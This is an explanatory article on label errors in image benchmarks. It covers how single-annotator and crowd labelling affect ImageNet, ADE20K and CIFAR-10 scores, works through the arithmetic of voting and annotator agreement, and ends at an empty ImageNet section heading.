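# Label errors in large image benchmarks: single-annotator labelling and the case for review

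## How image labels are made and how wrong labels change a score

An image benchmark is a fixed collection of pictures used to compare models, which are programs that have learned from examples to recognise what a picture shows. Each picture has an answer attached, called its label, which is one of the benchmark's classes ("cat", "pier", "barbershop"). Builders usually split a dataset into a training set, from which models learn, and a test set, which they keep back for scoring. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images on which a model's first answer matches the label. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

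Top-1 accuracy compares the model's answer with a person's. If the person was wrong, a model that recognises the object loses the point and one that makes the same mistake gets it. Researchers have long known that training sets contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) argue in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that treating test labels as correct is a fallacy, and that errors in them can mislead anyone choosing between models.

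### From pictures to published labels

Benchmark builders first collect images and define the classes. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine on commercial labelling platforms, using the example of a system that detects obstacles in front of a car. The developers might define a pedestrian as a human with both feet on the ground and a motorcyclist as a human with both feet on a two-wheeled vehicle. A rider waiting at a red light with one foot down fits neither definition, and people tend to discover such gaps only after labelling has begun. The developers turn the definitions into questions with a short list of permitted answers, such as "Is the object a pedestrian?" with the options "yes", "no" and "can't solve". Annotators practise on trial images and then receive tasks from an online queue. The platform combines their answers into one label per object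 and delivers the result. Other projects take shortcuts; in ImageNet, the search query that retrieved a picture typically determined its label.

In the study by Liao and colleagues, annotators on a professional platform gave new answers on two existing sets of street scenes, spending an average of only 0.9 seconds per answer on one set and 1.1 seconds on the other. About 4.2% of the answers on the first set and 5.2% on the second disagreed with the majority. These shares may not match the rate of wrong answers, because the majority may be wrong and because the study counts "can't solve" as disagreement. Such answers make up most of the 5.2%.

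Projects differ most in how many people look at each image. In single-annotator labelling, one person labels each image. In the extreme case, the same person labels the whole dataset, so any personal interpretation of a class affects all of it. More often, the builders divide the images among many annotators. Each annotator's habits then affect only their own share, but similar images in different shares may get different labels, and nobody can see the disagreement because no image has two labels. One-pass labelling means that the work stops once every image has a label.

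Builders who want more certainty can use a majority vote, in which several annotators label the same image independently and the builders keep the label that most of them gave. Five votes cost about five times as much as one. Under a fixed budget, each extra vote also leaves one fewer label for other images, and this trade-off is behind a theorem that favours one label per image. A cheaper option is a review step, in which a second person or a model looks at the existing label and may change it. Unlike a voter, a reviewer starts from someone else's answer and may accept a label they would never have chosen on their own. When annotators disagree, some projects replace the vote with adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the case or a senior annotator decides.

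### Four kinds of label error

Survey researchers have long treated an answer to a questionnaire as a measurement with some error in it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to labels and divides the error into three sources: the item, such as a blurred or half-hidden object; the annotator's lasting traits, such as expertise or carelessness; and the annotator's temporary state, such as tiredness or distraction. The street-scene answers broadly fit this division. In both sets, the image and the annotator each helped to predict which answers would go against the majority. Time spent working without a break clearly mattered in the larger set, but in the smaller one its effect disappeared once Liao and colleagues had accounted for image and annotator.

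For a benchmark's users the more useful distinction is between kinds of wrong label, because they call for different remedies.

A slip is a wrong answer from someone who could have given the right one. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use for testing, show a photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Seeing the mistake takes no special knowledge, and a second glance would probably have caught it.

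Another example is a photograph of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two species have evolved to look so alike that non-experts can hardly tell them apart, so a second annotator of the same kind would not have helped. The relabelling team identified the snake only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. This confusion is systematic, meaning that different non-experts are likely to give similar pictures the same wrong label.

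Some images do not clearly show which class they belong to. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a row of these images, all labelled "cat", with the share of annotators who called each one a cat when asked again, from 100% down to 4%. At the bottom of the range, most people saw a dog, a frog or a deer, and the label is probably wrong. Nearer the middle, people reasonably differ about the same few pixels, and the error lies in forcing the image into one class. A majority vote does not fix this, because it returns "cat" both for an image that everybody calls a cat and for one that 60% do. A soft label keeps the difference by recording a probability for each class, which for the second image would be 60% cat and 40% something else.

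The remaining kind of error is an object nobody labelled. One ImageNet picture is correctly labelled "barbershop", but it also shows a television (reflected in the mirror), a typewriter keyboard, a vase and two clocks, and ImageNet has classes for all of these. The missing labels are errors if the benchmark asks for every object in the picture, but not, strictly speaking, if it asks for a single label per image. Even under the single-label rule, a model that answers "television" is marked wrong.

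### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose that a share e of the test images have wrong labels. On the other images, a share of 1 − e, the score works as intended, and the model matches the label with some accuracy a. On the mislabelled images the model can win a point only by giving the same wrong answer as the label. Call the share of mislabelled images on which it does so m. The measured accuracy is the average of a and m, weighted by how many images each applies to:

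measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

Northcutt and colleagues use a weighted average of this form to work out how a ranking of models changes as mislabelled images take up more of a test set. The formula already shows what can go wrong. The second term rewards a model for repeating mistakes, and models may differ in how often they do that. Take two models and a test set with 10% wrong labels:

| | Accuracy on correctly labelled images (a) | Wrong labels reproduced (m) | Points from correct labels | Points from wrong labels | Measured accuracy |
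|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 85.5 | 2.0 | 87.5% |
| Model B | 93% | 50% | 83.7 | 5.0 | 88.7% |

Model B ranks first, although model A is more accurate on the correctly labelled images. B is unlikely to make up for this by correctly recognising more of the mislabelled images. It gives the wrong answer on half of them, so it would score at most 88.7% if every label were corrected. Model A would match that score by getting just 32% of the mislabelled images right.

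With these values of a and m, the order flips once wrong labels exceed 6.25% of the test set. Real benchmarks can have error rates well above that. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the relabelling by Volkov's team to count 11.1% of ImageNet's test labels as wrong. The gap between 20% and 50% in m is less plausible, since the numbers are invented for illustration. Northcutt and colleagues did find that models with higher scores on the original labels tended to reproduce more of the wrong ones, but correcting the wrong labels they had found in ImageNet hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. A reversal is therefore possible at realistic error rates, but only between two models with similar values of a and very different values of m.

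If m is the same for both models, wrong labels cannot change their order. They only shrink the gap between them. Random label noise comes close to this case. On a yes-or-no question, a randomly flipped label matches the model's answer exactly when the model is wrong about the picture, so m equals 1 − a, and the formula becomes e + (1 − 2e)a. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the same result in terms of errors, and traces it to work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988:

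measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × true error

If fewer than half of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, the more accurate model still scores higher on average over many test images. With 10% of labels flipped, models that are really 95% and 93% accurate would score 86.0% and 84.4%. The lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and telling the two models apart with the same confidence takes roughly one and a half times as many images. With 1,000 classes, a random wrong label will almost never match the answer of any model, so the order again holds.

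The danger therefore comes mainly from systematic errors. If people give sidewinders the same wrong name in both the training set and the test set, a model can learn the error in training and earn points for repeating it on the test. A model that learns such patterns more thoroughly will have a higher m, and its measured accuracy can't be used to tell those points from the ones it earned by recognising the animal.

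The formula also treats every label as either right or wrong, and the barbershop label is not clearly either. Guo finds that a further 30% of ImageNet's test images show several labelled objects, and counts their labels as correct. A model that names one of the other objects in such an image loses a point, and that loss is counted in a. Two models can therefore differ in a because one happens to choose the same object as the annotator more often.

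### How much a majority vote helps

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question about an image. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so using three annotators instead of one cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With five annotators, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

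Liao and colleagues generalise this calculation and prove that adding two more annotators to an odd number lowers the risk of a wrong majority only if each of them is more likely right than wrong on the image in question. Annotators nearly always meet this condition on average, but an average accuracy of 90% can include images that most people mislabel, and on those images voting makes a wrong label more likely. If 60% of annotators would mistake the sidewinder for a horned viper, a single label is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time.

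The bigger assumption is that annotators make errors independently. Suppose half of each annotator's errors have a common cause, such as a badly worded definition, so that all three give the same wrong answer on 5% of images, while their other errors remain independent. Each annotator is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is now right only 94.2% of the time. If they share all their errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single annotator. The majority can also be no more accurate than one annotator without any common cause, when the difficulty is concentrated in a few images. If three annotators are always right on four fifths of the images and guess between two labels on the rest, each is right 90% of the time, and so is their majority.

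Annotators can easily make the same mistakes. *Max-MIG* (2019), a paper on learning from crowdsourced labels, gives the example of junior experts whose errors are highly correlated because they all took advice from the same senior expert. Volkov and colleagues note that a majority vote reduces random errors but leaves the annotators' systematic biases in place. They also cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for classes that are hard to tell apart. For the snakes, then, it would make more sense to pay one herpetologist than nine more non-experts.

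### Agreement between annotators and with oneself

The true label of an image is usually unavailable, so builders often report how far their annotators agree. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and who agree on 70. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. One person chose "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so by chance alone they would both choose "statement" on 12% of the items and "request" on 42%, for a total expected agreement of 54%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible: (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The correction matters most when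 one class dominates. If 95% of the items belong to one class, two people assigning labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Even a high corrected figure is evidence only that the annotators understand the task in the same way. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two non-experts who agree on "Saharan horned viper" could likewise both be mistaken. Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people who were shown machine suggestions while labelling video, does not treat higher agreement alone as an improvement. The annotators may have stopped differing over trivial details, such as the exact moment an event begins, or real differences in judgement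 may have disappeared.

When each item has only one annotator, we can't measure agreement between annotators, but we can measure how consistent that annotator is. We give them some of the same items again, after long enough that they no longer remember their answers, and count how often the labels match. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 annotators label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. On average, annotators gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time, while two different annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed a lot on these texts, so the figures are little guide to how often someone would change their label for a clear photograph. They do show that a single person's label for a hard item depends partly on the day they gave it.

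An annotator can agree perfectly with their own earlier labels and still be wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of the claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of bone fractures. The claim is true, but an annotator without medical expertise marks it as false both times. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents whose grammar one scholar labelled alone. The scholar compared labels given to identical or nearly identical phrases weeks or months apart and found them highly consistent, but notes that this cannot show that a second annotator would have chosen the same labels. The result is also an upper limit on consistency across the whole collection, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

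A changed label does not always count against the annotator. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence and later labelled the same material again. They agreed with their own earlier labels more than with one another's, though neither level of agreement was very high. The researchers point out that perfect agreement with the first round would have meant that nobody had improved at the task in between.

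## ADE20K: 25,000 images labelled by one person

A single person labelled all of the roughly 25,000 images in ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes such as kitchens, streets and markets. Its main task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole picture. One common score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which the model's class matches the label. The annotator also relabelled some of the images months later, so ADE20K shows how consistently one careful person labels in a large, open-ended task.

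### One expert and a growing dictionary

In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) describe how they built the dataset. They chose photographs to cover 900 kinds of scene. An expert annotator used LabelMe, an online drawing tool, to outline every object, as well as walls, floors and sky, and typed in a name for each. The expert did the same for many parts of objects, such as a car's wheel, and for parts of parts, such as the wheel's rim. Where outlines overlapped, a program worked out which object was in front. The finished dataset had 2,693 classes of object and background and 476 classes of part.

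The expert built the list of classes while labelling, adding a name to a dictionary whenever something new came up. By the end, about one in every 300 newly outlined objects still belonged to a class not yet in the dictionary.

The expert, whom the paper does not name, was very probably Adela Barriuso, one of its authors. *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) describes her earlier work on SUN, a database that supplied some of ADE20K's photographs. Barriuso owned a clothes shop in Palma de Mallorca, had no training in computer vision, and labelled images between customers. By 2012 she had labelled more than 250,000 objects. She kept notebooks of the English names and their Spanish translations, sorted by topic, so that she would name objects consistently. When two Spanish words both translated as "screen", which she was already using for computers, she chose "folding screen"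 for one and "shower screen" for the other.

### Why the makers preferred one person

Zhou and colleagues give two main reasons for not using a crowd. Reliable annotators are hard to find, and annotators who choose their own names for objects choose different ones. When one person keeps the dictionary of names, the only inconsistencies left are that person's own lapses. They also argue that their expert was more thorough than outside annotators, and note that crowd work on another large dataset had needed several rounds of checking.

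The argument about names depends on the case for an open list. In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) used a fixed list instead when they added background classes such as grass and wall to an existing collection of photographs. They chose 91 mutually exclusive classes before annotation began. They point out that free naming leaves many classes with only a handful of examples and produces overlapping names, since one annotator may call a grassy field "grass" and another may call it "field". A single annotator can also switch between the two words.

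A fixed list of classes does not guarantee agreement either. When three annotators labelled each of 30 COCO-Stuff images, pairs of them agreed on 73.6% of the labels on average. Agreement was much higher for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with about 30 classes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that two annotators gave the same label to 96% of pixels in 30 images, after quality control and more than an hour and a half of work per image. So several people can label pixels consistently if the list is short and the labels are checked enough.

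ADE20K's main benchmark, a segmentation task, leaves out most of the dataset's vocabulary. It keeps only the 150 classes that cover the most pixels, which together account for 92.75% of all pixels in the dataset. A team could realistically have replaced the single annotator if the list had been limited to those 150 names. But the makers had to label everything first to find out which classes covered the most pixels, and they wanted the rare objects for other uses.

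### The same images six months later

To measure consistency, Zhou and colleagues picked 61 validation images at random (the validation set is the part of ADE20K on which researchers usually report scores). The expert labelled them again six months after the first time. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The researchers sorted the remaining 17.6% by cause:

- Outlines differed on 5.7% of pixels. Trees and buildings have complicated edges, and the expert traced them more precisely on some days than on others.
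- Names differed on 6.0%. A big car was a "car" in one round and a "truck" in the other, and a palm tree could become simply a "tree".
- Objects were missing from one of the two rounds on 5.9%, mostly because the expert had worked through a crowded scene more thoroughly one time than the other.

These three averages are almost equal, but the medians are 4.8%, 0.3% and 2.6%. In at least 31 of the 61 images, then, naming changed no more than 0.3% of the pixels. For the naming average to reach 6.0%, the other 30 images must have averaged about 12%, and Zhou and colleagues report that a few images account for most of it. In one of them, the expert labelled the same large region "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. A single change of name can relabel a large part of an image, whereas imprecise outlines change a thin strip of pixels in almost every image.

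ADE20K's 82.4% is well below the self-agreement of 96.6% to 98.7% that Caesar and colleagues found when one annotator labelled ten images twice, with three different drawing methods. However, that annotator had a fixed list of labels and only background to label, so the task was much easier. The ADE20K figure is also an average over 61 images, some of which lower it considerably. The repeated labels are public, though MIT CSAIL, which hosts the dataset, lists 64 images in the set instead of 61.

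### Two outside annotators

Zhou and colleagues also invited two outside annotators, both with experience of labelling images, to label 20 of the validation images. One differed from the expert on 58.5% of pixels and the other on 75%. The outsiders outlined 16 segments per image on average, and the expert 29. For the outsider who came closer to the expert, the paper breaks the difference down in the same way as in the repeat test:

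| Cause of the difference | Expert against own earlier labels (61 images) | Closer outsider against expert (20 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| Names | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| Missing objects | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| All differences | 17.6% | 58.5% |

Missing objects make up most of the outsider's total. They also hide some of the disagreement about names, because two people can only disagree about the name of an object they have both outlined. Among pixels without a missing object, the outsider's names differed from the expert's on about 23%, while the expert's own two rounds differed on about 6%. This is decent evidence for the makers' claim that one person names things more consistently than several people do, although it comes from one outsider and 20 images.

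The comparison with outsiders is much weaker evidence that the expert's labels were correct. The 58.5% figure compares two sets of labels, and it would be the same if we took the outsider's labels as the standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the differences to poor outlines by the outsiders, but they do not report that a third person checked the disputed pixels. Where the outsider left out an object that the expert had labelled, we should probably trust the expert, since people rarely draw a careful outline around something that isn't there. But the expert had spent years building up a personal vocabulary, so an outsider who used another reasonable name for the same object might be counted as inconsistent.

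Caesar and colleagues cite an agreement between annotators of 66.8% for ADE20K, a little below their own 73.6%. The 66.8% figure is almost exactly the average of 58.5% and 75%, the rates at which the outsiders disagreed with the expert, so they seem to have read disagreement as agreement. The outsiders agreed with the expert on 41.5% and 25% of pixels, or about 33% on average.

### Mistakes made twice

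The repeat test puts a lower limit on the expert's error rate. If only one label can be right for each pixel, at least one round is wrong wherever the two differ. They differ on 17.6% of pixels, so their average error rate must be at least 8.8%, though it could be lower if we accept both "palm tree" and "tree" for the same palm. The test sets no upper limit, because a mistake the expert made both times counts as agreement.

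Barriuso's notes on SUN show how such repeated choices arise. She did not label objects reflected in a mirror, anything behind glass or a closed window, or objects she could not name. She labelled a cake in a transparent container as "container", flowers in a pot as "plant", and cut flowers in a jar as "flowers". She acknowledged that some of these choices were arbitrary, and wrote of the window rule that one has to adopt some criteria "(unless somebody corrects me)".

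The mirror rule seems to have carried over to ADE20K, and it affects how people interpret the scores. Zhou and colleagues list reflected objects among the typical errors of a model they trained to outline individual objects. They later conclude from such errors that models are "still incapable of high-level reasoning". A model that outlines a chair in a mirror may have failed to notice the mirror, or it may have recognised a chair that the annotator had decided to leave out. The score is the same in both cases, and asking the same annotator again would not distinguish them.

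Whether an omission like this is a label error depends on how the class is defined. Rottmann and Reese (2022), in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, could find no descriptions of ADE20K's classes and had to infer them from the labels. If one annotator's habits are the only definition of a class, a habitual mistake is almost impossible to distinguish from a labelling rule.

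### Can a model score above 82.4%?

Zhou and colleagues treat the 82.4% as an approximate measure of human performance and suggest that it could be an upper bound for models. The bound is not strict, but if it were, the best model in their tests, which reached a pixel accuracy of 81.0%, would have almost no room for improvement.

A model can match an expert's labels more often than the expert's own second round of labelling does, because the second round contains new lapses and the model need not have any. Suppose the expert labels a certain patch of road "road" nine times out of ten and uses a different name each of the other times. Two rounds then match about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), while a model that always answers "road" matches the label 90% of the time. The advantage disappears where the expert is equally likely to choose either of two names, because two rounds then match half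 the time, and so does a model that always gives one of those names.

If the two rounds are independent and equally careful, a model that always gave the expert's most likely label would score between the expert's self-agreement rate and its square root. With self-agreement of 82.4%, the highest score a model could expect on the whole dataset is therefore between 82.4% and 90.8%, though these limits are uncertain because the sample had 61 images.

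*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) describes an automatic judge that agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Four annotators graded 168 images, and pairs of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. The judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time. This comparison favors the judge somewhat, because a majority grade has fewer lapses than one person's, but the judge also agreed with each individual at least as often as the average pair of annotators agreed.

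Two features of ADE20K might raise the limit further. The benchmark's 150 classes leave out most of the rare names, so disagreements about those no longer count. The expert also labelled the training images, so a model can learn the expert's conventions, including the wrong ones, from more than 20,000 examples.

### Later corrections and audits

Nobody appears to have relabelled ADE20K's validation set from scratch, as Volkov's team did for ImageNet, but researchers have changed parts of the dataset for other purposes. For *MSeg* (2021), crowd workers relabelled 221,323 outlined regions from several datasets, including ADE20K, to fit them all into one list of classes. For example, a "person" in ADE20K might become a cyclist or a motorcyclist.

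Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks*, kept ADE20K's outlines but replaced its class names. A model proposed more specific names for each region, and for the test images, five people chose the best one and settled disagreements by discussion. The 150 class names became 578. In a survey covering all the datasets they had renamed, 20 researchers preferred the new names in 82% of cases, which suggests the old names were often too vague, though not necessarily wrong.

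The part labels are clearly incomplete. Zhou and colleagues report that 76% of objects have labelled parts, but *OV-PARTS* (2023) puts the share below 15%, and *Visual Recognition by Request* (2022) puts it at about 15%. The 76% figure may describe only the validation images, since Zhou and colleagues say that the part labels are complete there but acknowledge that they are incomplete in the training set.

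The closest thing to an audit of the object labels is the study by Rottmann and Reese. They trained a network on the training images and ran it on the validation set, looking for regions where it confidently predicted a class that the labels did not show. They then checked the 200 most suspicious regions by eye and counted a label error only when they had no doubt. They confirmed about half (104 according to the paper's text, 110 according to its tables). They found real errors in 28 of the 33 regions that the network classified as floor. They could not confirm any of the 17 it classified as building, because ADE20K also has a class called "house" and nobody had written down the difference.

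This shows that the validation set contains at least a hundred or so clear errors, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the researchers looked only where they expected to find mistakes. The network had also learned from the same expert's labels, so it would tend to repeat the expert's habitual mistakes rather than flag them.

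## CIFAR-10: one worker's labels compared with many workers' labels

ADE20K has little to compare its labels with beyond 61 repeated images and 20 that outsiders labelled. For CIFAR-10, crowd workers have relabelled all 60,000 images, the training images three times each and the test images about fifty times each, so we can measure fairly directly what extra annotators add. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and a worker needs about five seconds to choose one.

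### How the official labels came about

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. Its makers started with tiny images that search engines had returned for particular words, so each image already had its search term as a provisional label. They paid students to check these labels. Each student took one class, looked through the images found with the class name or a narrower term (for "ship", also "cargo ship" and "frigate"), and rejected those that did not belong. The makers then checked every label themselves.

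The students were told that keeping a bad image was a worse mistake than dropping a good one. They were to keep an image only if they would probably have used the class name for its main object, and to drop it if two objects were about equally prominent. They were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing.

CIFAR-10 had a review step that covered every image, and its student annotators could discard any image they found doubtful. Annotators who must label every image in a set cannot do that, so we should expect CIFAR-10's labels to be unusually clean. One weakness of the procedure is that a student who is asked whether an image shows a cat already knows the expected answer. The dataset's makers seem to have noticed this, because they told students to accept a half-hidden object only if they might have named it correctly without the hint.

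### Three labels for each training image

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues created CIFAR-10N by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each task paid three cents, plus a possible bonus, for labelling ten images within two minutes. Three different workers labelled each image, and 747 people took part. The researchers blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but they didn't check anyone's labels against known answers, because they wanted to see the errors that ordinary crowd work produces. They count a label as wrong if it differs from the official one.

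On average, one worker's label was wrong 17.7% of the time. The majority label from three workers was wrong 9.0% of the time, with three-way ties broken at random. At least one of the three labels was wrong on 40.2% of the images.

Voting roughly halved the error rate. We can judge that result against what independent errors would give. If each worker is wrong on 17.7% of images, independently of the others, exactly two of the three are wrong on 7.7% of images and all three on about 0.6%. With ten classes, two wrong workers may also choose different labels, which produces a three-way tie that the random draw resolves correctly a third of the time. The voted label would therefore be wrong on 8.3% of images if two wrong workers always chose the same class, and on 5.7% if they never did.

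| | Observed | Predicted from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's label wrong | 17.7% | 17.7% (assumed) |
| At least one of three labels wrong | 40.2% | 44.2% |
| Majority label wrong | 9.0% | 5.7% to 8.3% |

The errors were concentrated on fewer images than chance would predict, so the majority vote's error rate was 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points higher than it would have been if the errors were independent.

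Majority voting helped most where individual workers were least accurate. Wei and colleagues had divided the images at random into ten batches, so the batches should have been about equally hard. In the best batch, a single label was wrong 13.3% of the time and the majority label 7.1%. In the worst, a single label was wrong 25.1% of the time and the majority label 10.8%. The researchers suspect that more people submitted careless or malicious answers in the worst batch. If so, voting removed most of the extra errors in that batch because careless people seldom make the same mistake on the same image. Most of the 7% that remained in the best batch are probably images that attentive people also get wrong.

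Much of the noise in the workers' CIFAR-10 labels is systematic. Workers confused trucks with automobiles, and one animal with another, far more often than they confused unrelated classes. The researchers also divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images and found that workers mislabelled the groups in different ways. When the researchers replaced the workers' errors with random ones at the same overall rates for each pair of classes, the differences between groups almost vanished.

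On about 0.5% of the images, all three workers chose the same class, which differed from the official one. Wei and colleagues treat the official labels as correct, so they count these as errors by the workers, but the workers may well have been right on some of them.

### About fifty votes for each test image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, had already collected votes on the 10,000 test images, also through Mechanical Turk. For their dataset, CIFAR-10H, 2,571 participants each labelled 200 images for $1.50 after practising, with no time limit. After every 20 images, an obvious one appeared as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 14 people who got more than a quarter of these checks wrong. That left 511,400 votes, between 47 and 63 per image.

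A single vote in CIFAR-10H is wrong about 5% of the time, according to Wei and colleagues, compared with nearly 18% in their own data. The classes are the same, and the images were divided at random between the training and test sets, so the difference must come mainly from the workers and their conditions. Discarding 14 people explains little of it, because keeping them would have raised the error rate by only about half a percentage point even if they had all clicked at random. The practice round, the higher pay and the lack of a deadline are more plausible causes, though nobody has tested them separately.

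One CIFAR-10H vote cost 0.75 cents and was wrong about 5% of the time. Three CIFAR-10N labels cost 0.9 cents before bonuses, and their majority was wrong 9% of the time. The comparison was not controlled, and the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a dataset builder with a small budget should consider improving working conditions before paying for more votes.

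Fifty votes are useful mainly because they show which images are ambiguous. Suppose that 60% of people would call an image a cat and 40% a dog. Three annotators will all give the same answer 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the image look clear. If 95% of people would say "cat", three annotators will still disagree 14% of the time. With 51 votes the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, because the expected counts for "cat" are about 31 and 48, and chance usually moves them by only a few votes. Finer distinctions remain uncertain, since an observed share of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

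Most CIFAR-10 test images are clear. On average, 95.4% of the votes for an image go to its most common label. Guo found that this label differs from the official one on 0.8% of the test images, or about 80. Independent mistakes by voters cannot explain these cases, because if everyone had a 5% chance of error on every image, a majority of fifty would practically never be wrong. People tend to see something in these images that doesn't match the official label.

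Guo counts all of these images as label errors, which is reasonable but not certain. The students and makers, unlike the crowd, knew which search term had found each image. For a blurry brown image found by searching for "deer", the official label may be right even if most people see a horse. Either way, a model that always gave the crowd's most common answer would score 99.2% on the official labels, so these images matter only when comparing models already close to that score.

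### Scoring a model against vote shares

Peterson and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a model's probabilities with an image's soft label instead of a single class. A common measure for this is cross-entropy, where p is the share of votes for a class, q is the probability that the model gives it, and a lower result is better:

cross-entropy = −Σ p log q, summed over the classes

For the image that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog, one model might predict these same probabilities, while another gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". If the official label is "cat", both models are correct under top-1 accuracy. Cross-entropy against that label is 0.51 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, so the overconfident model looks much better. Against the soft label, the values are 0.67 and 1.85, so the first model looks better.

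Whether the reversal is right depends on why the annotators disagreed. The first model is better if the image could show either animal, but the second is better if the image clearly shows a cat and 40% of the annotators were careless. A soft label doesn't distinguish careless mistakes from real doubt, so it is less informative when annotators are less careful.

Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels. Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and the networks became less confident when they were wrong. These results come from 2019 networks, each trained on just 9,000 images, so they are weak evidence about current models. The votes remain useful, however. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses them to compare models' uncertainty with people's, and *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) includes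 them in its experiments.

### More labels on ten datasets

Schmarje and colleagues tested the value of extra labels on CIFAR-10H and nine other datasets. The datasets include images of plankton, the seafloor, injured turkeys, pigs' tails and mouse bone. Agreement with the most common vote ranged from 65% for the pigs' tails to 95% for CIFAR-10H, the easiest of the ten.

The study concerns training labels, but its design shows where extra votes stop helping. The researchers either drew one, three, five or ten labels per training image from the votes they had, or labelled only some of the images. They then applied twenty methods for improving these labels, including a baseline that left them unchanged. Finally, they trained a fixed network on the resulting labels and compared its predictions on new images with the full set of votes.

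Median accuracy was about 55% with one label for a tenth of the images, about 69% with one label for every image, and only about 72% with up to ten labels for every image. The second gain was much smaller than the first, although both steps multiplied the number of labels by ten. Only eight of the twenty methods ran with more than one label for every image, so the two gains may not be strictly comparable. On the easier datasets, extra labels helped less or not at all. With ten labels per image, none of the methods for cleaning up labels clearly beat the baseline.

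Schmarje and colleagues conclude that one annotation is not enough. Their accuracy figures alone are fairly weak support for this, since the first label on each image accounted for most of the accuracy. Their better evidence is that the network's probabilities also matched the vote shares more closely with more labels, especially for methods that used soft labels. In one comparison, they kept the total number of labels fixed and varied how they spread them. Accuracy was higher when more images had a label. With soft labels, the match to the vote shares was better when a fifth of the images had five labels each, or a tenth had ten, than when every image had one. Labelling more images is therefore the better choice if only the top answer matters, but learning how sure a model ought to be requires several votes on at least some images.

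The design favours extra votes in one respect, because the votes also define the correct label. If most annotators misread a pig's injury, a network that learns the same mistake is scored as correct. The seafloor images had only four or five votes each on average, so drawing ten labels per image mostly repeated the same votes.

### Small pictures and few classes

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 to study disagreement partly because people disagree more about low-resolution images. They note that people make so few errors on sharp photographs with clearly separate classes that a small number of votes would reveal little. Error rates measured on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images may therefore overstate the rates for ordinary photographs of the same ten classes.

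A longer list of classes has the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues also collected one label for each training image in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes and images of the same size. Workers first chose one of 20 groups and then a class within it, with example pictures to help. Even so, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, and 25.6% were in the wrong group. In a trial, combining three workers' labels reduced the errors less than it had for CIFAR-10. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one wrong class more often than the right one, so collecting more labels might only have confirmed the mistake for many of these images.

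Some of the CIFAR-100 errors also come from images with two prominent objects, a problem CIFAR-10's makers had largely avoided by rejecting such images. Several images show a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so Wei and colleagues had to count the many workers who answered "man" as wrong.

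## ImageNet: what the original labelling question missed

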